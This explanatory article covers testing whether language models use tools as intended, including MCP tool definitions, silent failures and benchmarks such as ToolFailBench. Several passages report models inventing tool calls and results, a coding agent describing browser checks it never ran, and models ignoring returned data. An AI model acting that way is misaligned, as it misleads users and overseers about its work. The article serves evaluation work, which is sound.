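# Testing Whether a Language Model Uses Its Tools as Intended

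## What the model sees of a tool, and what code tests leave out

A language model produces text, so another program has to do tasks such as looking up an invoice, sending an email or searching the web. Developers provide tools for these tasks, which are functions the model can request by name. The model is given a tool definition, a short text containing the tool's name, a description of what it does and a list of its inputs, but not the tool's code. A tool can therefore work exactly as its programmer intended and still lead to wrong answers, because the model calls it at the wrong time, fills in the wrong values or misinterprets the result. Conventional software tests miss these failures because they run the code and check its output without involving the model. Catching them requires a model-in-the-loop test, in which a tester gives a real model a request and the tool definitions, then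 scores what the model does.

### One tool call, step by step

The software around the model is the harness. It passes the model the tool definitions, executes the calls and hands back the results. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on that company's Claude models, breaks the loop into five steps:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request together with the tool definitions.
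2. The model replies with a structured call, which names a tool and gives values for its inputs.
3. The harness picks out those values and runs the tool's code with them.
4. The harness sends the model a new request, which contains the earlier messages, the call and the result.
5. The model answers the user, or it emits another call and the loop goes round again.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same flow, using the example of a user who asks about the weather in Paris. The model writes a call, as text, to `get_weather` with Paris as the location. The harness, not the model, runs the function and gets back a temperature of 25 and the unit "C". The model then writes a sentence reporting the result.

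Anthropic runs its web search tool on its own servers, so developers who enable it don't have to write the loop that runs each call and returns the result to the model. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a newer arrangement, in which the model writes a small program that calls the tools and condenses their results. The model still has to write that program without seeing the tools' code.

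Tool definitions reach the model as text. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, the block of instructions that accompanies the conversation, where they take up part of the limited space the model can read and are billed as input. Anthropic also builds a system prompt from them, and its *Define tools* shows the template. A tool's description is in effect part of the prompt, so a developer who rewords it can change the model's behaviour without changing any code.

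### Tool definitions and the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting tools to a harness, so each tool doesn't need its own method. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Programs that offer tools are called servers. The harness sends a server a `tools/list` message to find out which tools it offers and a `tools/call` message to request that it run one. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the release post by Model Context Protocol (2026).

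Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page for tools, has detailed rules for the input schema, the machine-readable list of a tool's parameters with their types and allowed values. It also has rules for which characters a tool's name should contain. Its list of fields describes the description only as a "Human-readable description of functionality", so whoever writes it decides what to cover.

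Here is a complete definition in the MCP format. The tool is invented, and so is the billing system behind it.

```json
{
  "name": "list_invoices",
  "description": "Returns a customer's invoices",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": { "type": "string" },
      "since": { "type": "string", "format": "date" }
    },
    "required": ["customer_id", "since"]
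  }
}
```

The schema defines two inputs, both required, and the second must be a date. But the definition doesn't specify which date. It could be the day the company issued the invoice, the day payment is due or the day the money arrived. The definition also omits the unit for the amounts returned.

MCP lets a tool definition include an optional output schema that describes the tool's results, and the specification's weather example uses one to mark a temperature as Celsius. The basic fields that OpenAI and Anthropic list for a tool definition don't include an output schema, so whether the model reads one depends on the harness. A developer is safest assuming that the model has to guess any unit missing from both the description and the result.

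### The hidden implementation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, put the situation formally. A tool is a tuple of four parts,

tool = ⟨name, description, schema, implementation⟩,

and the model observes only the first three, which they call the metadata M. Given a user's query q, the model picks the tool for which the probability P(tool | q, M) is highest, or it picks no tool. As a picture of a real model this is rough. The model reads the whole catalogue, the set of tools on offer, so one tool's chances depend on its neighbours. The formula also stops at the choice of tool, before the model has filled in any values or read any result. What matters for testing is that the implementation does not appear among the things the probability depends on.

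Suppose two versions of `list_invoices` had identical definitions, but one filtered by issue date and the other by due date. Until the first result comes back, the model has the same input in both cases, so it is equally likely to call either version with any given values. If the question is about when invoices went out, that call suits only the first version. Testing the code of either version wouldn't reveal this, since both may be free of bugs. The first result can help if it has the right labels. For example, the model would be unlikely to misread an amount of 125000 in a field named `amount_cents`.

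The same implementation can also have two different definitions. Anthropic gives a good and a poor definition of a tool called `get_stock_price`. The poor description reads "Gets the stock price for a ticker." The good one adds that the ticker must belong to a company on a major US exchange, that the price is the latest trade in US dollars, and that the tool returns nothing else about the company. A unit test gives the same result for both because it never loads the description. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in tool performance, but the page offers this as advice and includes no measurements to support it.

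*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates a tool definition into two parts. The name and schema form the syntactic interface, which fixes how to make a call. The description is the semantic contract, which covers when to use the tool, how to understand an input beyond its type, and what effects to expect. MCP has no built-in check that the description matches the code, and some descriptions contradict the code. The description of `list_invoices` is true but leaves out information the caller needs.

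A model knows only a tool's definition, except for a few common tools, such as a text editor and a command shell. Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for these and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with them, so it expects more reliable calls than with a home-made equivalent. Claude has had no such training on a company's own invoice tool. For that case, OpenAI suggests an "intern test": could a person use the function correctly with only what the model was given? With the definition above, an intern would have to ask about the date and the unit or guess, and so would a model.

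### A tool that passes all its tests

In the invented example, `list_invoices` filters by due date and returns amounts in cents, both reasonable choices for a billing system. The company using it has sent its customer Acme one invoice this autumn, for $1,250, issued on 6 October and due on 5 November. A user asks how much the company has billed Acme since 1 October. The model calls the tool with Acme's ID and that date, receives 125000 and reports $125,000 instead of $1,250.

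It also filtered by due date, although the question was about when invoices were issued. This doesn't affect the total here, because both of the invoice's dates fall after 1 October. If the data also included an invoice issued on 12 September and due on 12 October, the total would be wrong even if the cents were corrected.

This is a silent failure because the trace, the full record of the run with its messages, calls, results and final answer, contains no error, refusal or retry. The Model Context Protocol specification defines two types of error message. Protocol errors cover problems such as a call to an unknown tool. Execution errors cover problems such as an out-of-range date, and should go back to the model so that it can correct itself. Neither type occurs here.

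A *unit test* calls the tool's function directly, with values the programmer picked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes such tests the base of a testing pyramid, in which the lower layers contain many fast tests. It gives examples for a web search tool: a normal query, an empty query that must raise an error, a failed connection, and a rate limit that must trigger a retry. A similar suite for `list_invoices` would store a few invoices, request those since 1 October, and assert that the function selects by due date and returns 125000 for a bill of $1,250. These assertions are correct, and the programmer could write them because they already knew that the function returns amounts in cents.

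*Schema validation* checks the form of a call, and can do so while the model is writing. The mode described in Anthropic's *Strict tool use* restricts the model, token by token, to output that the schema allows. A booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers then receives 2 and never "two", and the call always names a real tool. But 2 also passes when three people are travelling. The date 2026-10-01 is valid whichever date the tool filters on, and 125000 is valid in any currency unit.

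An *integration test* runs several parts together, often with a scripted stand-in for the model. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) develops this approach, using traces to record a run, mocks to make the model's replies reproducible and assertions to check the outcome. Its case studies report faster diagnosis and wider coverage, but they are qualitative and include no measured comparison with development without such tests. For `list_invoices`, such a test would show that the harness finds the tool, delivers the two values intact and returns the result. But whoever wrote the script also wrote the call and the final answer, so the test would still pass if the tool's description were nonsense.

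Developers still have much to do on the software side. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined ten widely used open-source agents, focusing on the harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that unpacks a tool call. The projects' own tests ran 44% of this code's lines on average, with a range of 5% to 93%. When the researchers planted small artificial faults in the code, the tests caught about a third of them. Better coverage would find real bugs, since the team's own test generator found 122, but it would not show whether a model understands `since`.

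Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, read 3,037 actively discussed issue reports from four agent projects and found 255 bugs that appear only when the harness mishandles a particular model response. The largest group, 108, were silent errors. In one, a coding agent described a series of checks it said it had run in a browser, but the log contained no such tool calls. Since a silent error enters a bug tracker only after somebody notices it, 108 of 255 probably understates their share. Most of these bugs have nothing to do with a poor tool description, but as in the Acme case, each component looks fine when inspected alone.

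A model-in-the-loop test uses the real model. The tester asks the Acme question in a user's words, supplies the tool definition unchanged, and compares the answer with $1,250. This is the only test whose result depends on how a model reads "Returns a customer's invoices", but the result varies between runs. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes a tool as a contract between a deterministic system and a non-deterministic agent. When asked whether to bring an umbrella, for example, an agent might call the weather tool, answer from general knowledge or ask where the user is. One pass is therefore weak evidence, and it applies only to the model, catalogue and harness tested.

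Ordinary test frameworks offer limited help in checking how a model uses its tools. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that *PyTest*, the usual choice for Python, has no ready-made assertions about a sequence of tool calls or about results that vary between runs. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found conventional tests in 87.3% of them, but evaluations, benchmarks or adversarial tests in only 49.7%. That second category is broad, and the reviewers recorded whether such material was present, not whether it worked, so the share of projects that check how a model uses their tools must be lower. Some of the evaluations for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, do check whether the agent chooses the expected sequence of tools.

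Anthropic found this kind of failure when it launched web search for Claude. The model was "needlessly appending 2025" to its queries, which biased the results and made them worse. Neither a unit test of the search code nor a schema would have caught this, because a query that ends in a year is a valid string and, for some questions, the best one. The fault was visible only in the calls the model made. Anthropic corrected it by improving the tool's description, but gives neither the old wording nor the new, and no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the searches improved or which words made the difference.

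## How models misuse tools that work

A model can misuse a working tool in eight ways. It can skip a tool it needs, call one when it doesn't need any, or pick the wrong one. It can fill in the wrong values, as Claude did when it added a year to its searches, or make its calls in the wrong order. It can also ignore a result, misread it, or report something that no tool returned.

### Calling too little and too much

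Models sometimes skip a tool call they need. For example, a user might ask for Nvidia's current price-to-earnings ratio, and the model might answer with a figure from its training data instead of using its stock-quote tool. In *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether agents follow written policies, 58% of the failed checks involved a required call that the agent never made.

A model can skip a tool call it needed and still answer correctly, so a test that compares only final answers can miss the mistake. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) gave two models artificial tasks in which one available call would settle the question, and instructed them not to guess. On 64 cases that needed evidence, an automatic rule added 21 calls that the model had left out. Of the 21 answers the model had originally given without those calls, 10 were wrong and 11 were right by accident.

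The opposite failure is calling a tool unnecessarily. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a tool and easy tasks such as naming the capital of France. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 of these tasks. Needless calls waste time and money, and can also make answers worse. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), Gemini 3 scored 11.49% lower with tools than without them.

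A tool can keep a model from answering a question even when the model doesn't call it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on questions they could answer from their own knowledge, with and without a related but unnecessary tool. The share of questions they answered fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share fell from 99.4% to 23.4%. That model called the tool in 7.8% of trials, so it usually neither called the tool nor answered, a failure that a tester would miss by counting only needless calls.

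### The wrong tool, the wrong values and the wrong order

*Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) tests models on 86 functions like those a home assistant uses. One, `get_user_inventory`, returns the devices a user owns, and another, `get_device_inventory`, returns warehouse stock. Both names could suit a question about "my devices", so the model has to tell the tools apart by their descriptions. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) builds its catalogue around tools that are easy to confuse in this way. For example, it offers a `create_event` tool when the user wants to change an existing event, and a model that calls it leaves two events in the calendar.

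A model can attend to the right tool and still fail to choose it. In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) measured how much attention models gave each tool definition in failed cases from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool calls. The correct tool received the most attention in 80% of the failures, against 21% by chance. Moving its definition or repeating it in the prompt fixed at most 23% of the failures, while interventions inside the model fixed 59% to 91%. Neither prompt change reworded the definitions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a clearer description would have helped.

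*Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model passing a wrong argument value. The tool `publication_year.find` has the description "Fetches the year a particular scientific work was published" and takes an input named `work_title`. When a user asks about Newton's law of universal gravitation, the model passes "Law of Universal Gravitation", but the tool needs the title of the book in which Newton published the law. The schema accepts either string. When the description specifies the "full title", the model correctly passes *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*. The added words work only because they prompt the model to use what it already knows about which book contains the law.

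Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, sorted argument errors into five types, using runs of an older model, ToolLLaMA:

- The model leaves out information that the task requires.
- It adds a restriction that the user never asked for, such as a limit on the number of results.
- It invents the name of a parameter.
- It supplies a value that doesn't fit the task.
- It supplies a value in the wrong type, range or format.

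In one of their cases, a user asks about Australia, and the tool's `region` parameter takes an abbreviation. The tool rejects "Australia", which at least gives the model a chance to try again, but it accepts "US" and returns data for the wrong country. However, whether a tool rejects a badly formed value depends on its code. *Beyond Perfect APIs* includes a shipping tool that expects "UPS-16", but models tend to pass only the "16" from the conversation.

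Order matters when one call depends on another. In the same benchmark, a model must switch a lamp on before it sets the colour. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, `update_event` needs an event's ID, so a model that calls it before looking up the event has no valid ID to supply. Models seem to get the order wrong less often than they leave a step out. In only 2% of the failed checks in *MANTRA* did the agent make the right calls in the wrong order. Another 18% were ordering rules that failed because the agent never called one of the tools in the rule.

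### Ignored, misread and invented results

A model can call a tool correctly and then ignore the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gives the example of a stock-price tool that returns $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180. A model that reports $180 has ignored the tool's result.

Agents can also fail to report the correct value when a tool's output is long. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents ran a program that simulates the chemistry of water and writes reports of up to 846,800 characters. Some agents received the report in the tool result. Others received a table of contents and chose which lines to read, a method many harnesses now use to save space. The correct value was in both groups' reports about equally often, but the second group gave it as their answer less often.

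A model can also use a result but misread it. The Acme answer of $125,000 came from reading cents as dollars. In *Beyond Perfect APIs*, a user wants a meal in 20 minutes, and the recipe search returns a sponsored entry among the real matches. The model recommends the sponsored recipe, which takes 46 minutes. Such irrelevant material reduced the performance of strong models by 27.3% on average, more than any other complication in the benchmark. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) describes a service that returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records".

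Finally, the model can make up a result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studied this with questions whose exact answers were available only through a tool. The models made a well-formed call, received an unusable reply, and in some cases stated an exact value anyway. Models also invent results when they have made no call at all. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an assistant for metal 3D printing that uses tools to call a separate prediction model. Without that connection, the language model did not report in any of 725 runs that its tools were missing. In 80.4% of runs it wrote a fake tool call as ordinary text, and in 17.5% it also wrote a fake result, such as a "spatter index of 1.41" with a confidence interval.

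The harness can cause some fabricated tool use. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of runs that ended in wrong answers, depending on the model. In nearly all the commercial models' traces that had no tool call, the model had written a call and a final answer in the same response. The harness read the final answer first and ended the run, so the call never executed. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of traces under this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in calling format. A tester who sees invented results should check that the harness ran the calls before blaming the model or the tool description.

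### ToolFailBench: similar totals, different failures

A single success rate combines all these failures. Soni designed ToolFailBench, published in July 2026, to measure some of them separately. It has 1,000 tasks, 200 each in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each field, 150 tasks require a tool and 50 are controls that the model should answer directly. The controls are questions such as how dollar-cost averaging works, and the model has the same nine tools available as in the other tasks.

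The tasks that require a tool are traps. Each mock tool returns a value that differs from the one a model is likely to have picked up in training, so a correct answer from memory is very unlikely. The model receives the question and may call a tool. The harness then supplies the planted value, and the model must write its answer without further calls. A rule-based program and two LLM judges (language models that grade the run) label each trace by majority vote. There are four failure labels:

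- *Tool-Skip*: the model made no valid call to a tool it needed.
- *Result-Ignore*: it called the tool but didn't use the returned data.
- *Output-Fabrication*: it called the tool but added invented data.
- *Unnecessary-Tool-Use*: it called a tool on a control task.

Soni compared 19 models. Grok-4.3 did best, using its tools cleanly on 86.33% of the tasks that required one, although its lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. Even so, it failed on about one in seven of these tasks, with instructions about as forceful as a developer could write. The finance prompt, for example, requires the model to call a tool for any specific value and never to replace the returned value with a remembered one.

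The table shows six of the models. The first four columns of figures cover the tasks that required a tool and add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The last column covers the control tasks.

| Model | Clean use (%) | Skipped (%) | Ignored (%) | Invented (%) | Needless calls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33 | 11.80 | 1.74 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.33 | 19.87 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
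| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.14 | 14.17 | 5.48 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.28 | 28.53 | 5.11 | 1.08 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58 | 24.23 | 11.17 | 2.02 | 77.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32 | 20.64 | 30.43 | 1.61 | 98.39 |

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini have almost the same total, but Qwen3.6-27B skipped more calls and GPT-5.4-Mini ignored results about eight times as often. A developer using Qwen3.6-27B would want to make it call tools more readily, while a developer using GPT-5.4-Mini would also have to look at how it handles results. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B are less than three points apart on clean use, but Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 78% of the control tasks and Qwen2.5-7B on none.

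Llama-3.1-70B called the right tool on roughly 76% of the tasks that needed one, and it called some tool about as often on tasks that needed none. Whether it called a tool seems to have depended little on the question. Size doesn't explain this, since Qwen2.5-72B is about as large and made no needless calls. Qwen2.5-72B answered 98% of the control tasks correctly, compared with 9% for Llama-3.1-70B.

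On the tasks that required a tool, *Tool-Skip* was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, but the judges' instructions also apply this label when a model calls the wrong tool or refuses to answer. The benchmark therefore doesn't distinguish a model that never looked for a tool from one that confused two of the nine tools, and someone writing tool descriptions would treat those problems differently. The tasks also have only one round of calls, so they can't show whether a model calls tools in the wrong order or recovers from a mistake. Most of the models are small or have since been replaced, so the failure types are a better guide to current models than the failure rates.

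Models ignored tool results much more often in some fields than in others. Leaving out the two Llama models, the median model ignored 12.24% of results in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity, as scored by the rule-based program. Soni suggests that models have strong associations with particular share prices and market values, which compete with what the tool returns. If so, models are most likely to ignore a tool's result when they already have a plausible answer.

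### When a model needs a tool

ToolFailBench specifies in advance which tasks need a tool. That works for a planted share price, which no model could know, and for Acme's invoices. It works less well for a calculator or a web search, because only some models can reliably multiply two four-digit numbers. Three studies from 2026 therefore determine whether a given model needs a tool by what it does without one.

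In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) say a model needs a tool for a task when its score without the tool falls below an acceptable level. They separate need from utility, which is the score with the tool minus the score without it. A model may need a tool and still gain nothing from it, for example because a search returns poor results. If a model gets a perfect score without the tool, using it can't raise the score and may lower it.

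One test used 500 requests to describe people, places and other things that had come up in real conversations with ChatGPT. An LLM judge scored the accuracy of each description. Without web search, GPT-OSS-120B fell short on 350 requests and did well on the other 150. Search improved 44% of the answers in the first group but made 32% of the answers in the second group worse.

When models could choose whether to search, how often they did so varied widely. Mistral-3.1-24B never searched and scored 0.70, but it scored 0.83 when the harness made it search every time. Llama-3.2-3B always searched. GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of requests and scored 0.85, the same as it did without search. It would have scored 0.94 if it had searched on exactly the requests where search helped. That figure is too high because it takes the better of two scores for each request after the fact, and some of the difference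 between the two is luck. A model that chose perfectly would probably gain less than 0.09.

Sun and colleagues use a pass-or-fail version in their benchmark, When2Tool, where a task needs a tool if the model fails it without one. The benchmark has 18 simulated environments covering three reasons a model might need a tool: the calculation is too large to do unaided, the model doesn't know the fact, or the procedure has too many steps to trace without error. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. The hardest factual questions are about fictional people and events, so that no model can have learned the answers.

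Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, set the strictest test. They run each question ten times without tools and count the model as needing a tool if it fails even once. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of failing at least once in ten runs, whereas a single run would label the same question as needing a tool only 5% of the time. The strict rule makes sense where even an occasional wrong answer is a serious problem. Because the label depends so much on the rule, rates of "skipped" calls from different studies aren't comparable unless the definitions match.

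By this definition, the four small models that Cheng and colleagues tested made the wrong decision on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones. The type of error varied by model and by task. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made a needless call on 38.2% of the questions and skipped a needed one on 3.5%, while Llama-3.2-3B made a needless call on 15.0% and skipped a needed one on 39.0%. On the factual questions, Qwen3-8B skipped needed calls more often than it made needless ones.

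A blanket instruction to use tools less can therefore reduce useful calls as well as unnecessary ones. Sun and colleagues told models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly, and the models made fewer calls on both easy and hard tasks. For each call saved per task, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Asking the model to reason first about whether it needed a tool sometimes lowered accuracy too. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described calls without making them.

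Sun's and Cheng's teams both argue that models contain more information about when they need a tool than their behaviour suggests. Each team trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to predict whether the model needed the tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, Sun's classifier ranked the first higher 89% to 96% of the time. Cheng's team found a clear signal for arithmetic and a weaker one for factual questions, and traced most wrong decisions to the step between that signal and the tool call. These results are good evidence that the information is present inside the model, but weaker evidence that the model could act on it, since the researchers had to train a separate classifier to read it out.

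The utility of a call, meaning whether it would help, was harder to predict. Wu and colleagues trained similar classifiers to do this, but the classifiers did little better than the model's own choices, and adding the tool's description didn't reliably improve them. A model can estimate from the question alone how well it will do the arithmetic, but to estimate whether a search will help, it has to predict what the search will return.

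### Silent failures

Some of these mistakes produce an error. For example, a tool may reject a malformed region code or an update without a valid ID. Many others are silent failures like the Acme answer, where the trace contains no error, refusal or retry. In November 2026, *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) counted silent failures by two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, using 20 working tools whose descriptions each had one planted defect.

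| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,644 | 664 |
| Wrong answers | 1,597 | 303 |
| Silent wrong answers | 857 (54%) | 153 (50%) |

The stronger model gave a wrong answer in 46% of runs, against 60% for the weaker one, but about half of its wrong answers were still silent. These shares don't apply directly to tools in everyday use, because Huang planted the defects and favoured ones that seemed likely to fail silently. Huang expected 13 of the 20 tools to fail this way. But with the weaker model, seven of those 13 did so in most of their wrong answers, and so did four of the other seven. A developer therefore can't reliably predict from reading a tool's description which defects will show up in the logs.

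An error log records problems that software detects, such as a rejected value, a timeout or a crash. A silent failure produces no entry because each component worked correctly. The mistake is a mismatch between what the user asked and what the returned value means, and nothing in the harness compares the two. More detailed logging would preserve the 125000 and the "$125,000", but someone would still need to know that the correct answer was $1,250.

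Singh and colleagues looked for a related problem, which they call silent failure, in 15 scientific databases and services connected to an AI agent. In a silent failure, a call appears to succeed but returns incomplete or ambiguous information without warning. They confirmed 91 cases. Of these, 52 arose in the services' own interfaces and 25 in the code that adapts those interfaces for agents, so the agent itself was seldom the source. Their method makes this result more likely, because they searched the documentation for gaps and then tested those gaps. They also noticed that the agent usually told the user about an outage or a failed login, but often didn't mention that results might be cut short.

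Models can't be relied on to notice when a tool returns a wrong value that looks plausible. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) planted faults in tools across 1,920 trials with six models. When the tool reported an error, the models treated it as a problem 91.3% of the time. When the tool returned a plausible wrong value, they did so 58.8% of the time. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of that 58.8% was probably false alarms that happened to be right. Telling the models to check the result after every call did not close the gap between reported errors and plausible wrong values.

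## Checking a description before running a model

Developers can find many gaps in a tool definition by reading it closely before they pay for any model runs. The free text deserves most attention because the formal parts are usually sound, as is the schema of `list_invoices`. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 locally run servers at random and tried once to start each of them. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, none of which had a serious formal error in its input schema.

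### Seven questions for one definition

A reader tries to answer seven questions using only the tool definition the model will see. The reader should be someone who didn't write the tool, because the author already knows the answers and may not notice that the definition omits them. The reader then answers the same questions from the code. The definition is wrong if the two answers to a question conflict, and incomplete if only the code settles it.

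The table applies this to `list_invoices`, adding a few details to the invented billing system.

| Question | Answer from the definition | Answer from the code |
|---|---|---|
| What does the tool do? | It returns a customer's invoices | It returns only those due on or after a given date |
| When should the model use it, and when not? | No answer | It suits questions about due dates, and can't filter by issue date |
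| What formats and units do the inputs need? | `since` is a date and `customer_id` is any text | `since` is a due date, and an ID looks like "C-1042" |
| Do the inputs depend on each other or on another tool? | Both are required | The ID comes from a separate customer search |
| What does the result mean? | No answer | Amounts are in cents, and paid invoices count too |
| Does a call change anything? | "Returns" suggests not | It only reads data |
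| How does it differ from similar tools? | No answer | `list_payments` covers money received |

The wrong answer about Acme came from the missing unit, which a sentence in the description would fix. The date problem is harder to fix because the tool can't filter by issue date. The model could request every invoice due since 1 October and discard those issued earlier, but only if each invoice in the result includes its issue date. Otherwise, the developer has to change the code as well as the description.

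Small details about format can matter a lot. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, the order-lookup tool's description includes a warning that order IDs begin with "#". Huang deleted only that warning and its example. The call count for the tasks rose from the minimum to 17.4 times the minimum, with each wrong answer counted as the full budget of 25 calls.

A reader will also spot text that can't be right. Guo and colleagues found a tool that rates how walkable an address is. Its `format` input selects the file format of the reply, but the description was "Type of result to return: (movie, series, episode)", which somebody had apparently copied from a film database. A schema check would miss this error because the field is a string and has a description.

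Side effects are easy to miss because a tool can do its main job even if its description doesn't mention them. Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that also saves the city to the user's history and reports the query to an analytics service. MCP has four optional labels for side effects, which mark whether a tool only reads, whether it may destroy data, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it reaches outside systems. In Afsar's sample, 58.8% of tools had none of these labels.

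A label can also be present but uninformative. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 98,291 tools on remote servers and found the "destructive" label on 65.8% of them. The label is meaningful only for a tool that can change data, and only 12.9% of the tools had a label that applied. These labels are separate from the name, description and input schema, so a model may never receive them. A developer whose tool deletes or sends something should say so in the description.

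### How often the useful information is missing

Guo and colleagues checked the original descriptions of media and finance tools from a large collection of public web services for five kinds of useful information. Only 3.3% explained when to use the tool rather than another, 11.6% listed what the result contains, and 9.9% gave the allowed formats or values of an input. 0.3% named another tool that supplies an input, and 0.3% explained which inputs must be used together or cannot be combined.

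The two lowest figures are less bad than they look, because a tool with one input can't have a rule linking two inputs, and many tools don't depend on other tools. Even after the researchers had language models rewrite the descriptions, they covered links between inputs for at most about a fifth of tools, and links to other tools for about a third. The other three kinds of information apply to nearly every tool, so leaving them out is harder to justify. None of the five kinds covers side effects.

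Programmers left rules out of documentation long before language models read it. *An Empirical Study on API Parameter Rules* (Zhong, Meng and colleagues, 2020) examined nine widely used Java libraries and found 5,334 parameters with a rule about acceptable values. The rule existed only in the code for 86.2% of them, only in the documentation for 10.3%, and in both for 3.5%. Some rules concerned a single value, such as a separator that must be exactly one character, and others linked two inputs, such as lists of latitudes and longitudes that must have equal length.

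The 86.2% is probably somewhat high, because the search counted a documentation sentence as a rule only if it contained a word such as "must", "should" or "may". But the search of the code found only rules that stop the program with an error when a caller breaks them. A search like this would miss the cents and the due date in `list_invoices`, because they never trigger an error and the description doesn't mention them. They are also more dangerous than rules that raise an error, because the caller gets no sign of the mistake.

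### Description defects in 10,831 servers

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published the largest survey of defects in MCP descriptions, covering 10,831 servers. They extracted each tool's description and code, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, list the problems it found in each pair. The model put each problem in an existing category if one was similar enough and otherwise started a new one. The researchers then sorted the categories by hand into four dimensions, with 18 types of defect in all.

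| Dimension | Defects and number of cases |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: the description matches the code | Wrong meaning for a parameter (3,449), unclear limits (1,137), behaviour left out (931), behaviour the code lacks (572), wrong parameter type (203), inconsistent behaviour (72) |
| Functionality: the purpose and the occasion for use are clear | Repeated tool name (7,894), confusing account of the function (3,572), no conditions for use (2,972), confusing conditions for use (1,583) |
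| Completeness: the model has what it needs to call the tool and use the result | Return value not described (3,093), parameter not described (1,285), side effects missing (773), parameter type not described (14) |
| Conciseness: no wasted text | Irrelevant detail (2,904), too many technical terms (467), useless qualifiers (324), repeated description of the function (154) |

The paper sometimes treats these as counts of servers and sometimes as counts of tools, so they are better for ranking the defects than for estimating exact rates. The largest count is for generic names such as `read_file` that recur across servers, which cause confusion only when one harness offers several of those servers together. In Afsar's sample, no two tools from different servers had closely similar wording when their names and descriptions were compared together, so a good description can often distinguish tools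 with the same or similar names.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the defects affect a model's choice of tool. They kept the code of ten servers fixed and had a language model write descriptions that were good or poor on one dimension at a time. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers so only the descriptions could guide the choice. Each server received 100 requests, ranging from "Read file" to detailed instructions with a full path. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini selected the tool.

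| Dimension | Good description (%) | Poor description (%) | Difference, all requests (points) | Difference, briefest requests (points) | Difference, fullest requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 17.8 | 6.2 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Accuracy | 15.9 | 7.1 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| Completeness | 14.3 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Conciseness | 10.6 | 9.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Clearly explaining what the tool does and when to use it helped most, especially when the request was short. Accuracy and completeness mattered more when the user supplied details for the model to match against the description. The paper marks the overall difference for conciseness as statistically significant, but with 1,000 requests for each version, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The experiment gives little reason to shorten a description if doing so makes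 it less clear, accurate or complete.

In a second experiment, the researchers collected ten groups of five real servers that do the same job, such as managing files or calendars, and rewrote one description in each group to meet their standard. GPT-4o-mini chose the rewritten server for 72% of requests, with a range of 65% to 81% across the groups. The baseline was the 20% expected from random choice, rather than the server's share before the rewrite, so the experiment doesn't isolate how much the rewrite added.

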